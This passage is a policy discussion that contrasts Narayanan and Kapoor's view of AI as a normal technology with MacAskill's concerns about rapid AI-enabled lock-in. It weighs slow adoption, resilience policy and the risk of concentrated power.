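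Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, disagree with MacAskill mainly about speed and permanence. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building useful products, and both from the much slower process of getting people and organisations to adopt them. A hospital that wants to use a better model, for example, has to test it, train its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake. Because of these delays, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades and to leave time for corrections.

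They also recommend different policies. They want governments to build resilience, so that society can absorb harm and recover, and they oppose keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted companies. They think such restrictions would concentrate power and make society more fragile. If MacAskill is right about lock-in, this warning matters even more, because a policy meant to prevent one catastrophe could help someone make a bad regime permanent.

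Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform every workplace within a few years, but lock-in might require only control of the army, the police and the AI systems. MacAskill also expects governments to adopt AI more slowly than companies, because of rules on privacy and procurement. But a frightened government can ignore such rules. The United States built an atomic bomb in about three years once it feared that Germany might build one first.

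Having time to correct a mistake doesn't guarantee that anybody will. Coal and oil spread over two centuries, and governments are still struggling to replace them decades after scientists established that burning them warms the planet. Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be stronger if governments and companies that had given AI important powers later took some of them back without great difficulty, and weaker if they could no longer do without the AI or if whoever controlled it could refuse to give those powers up.
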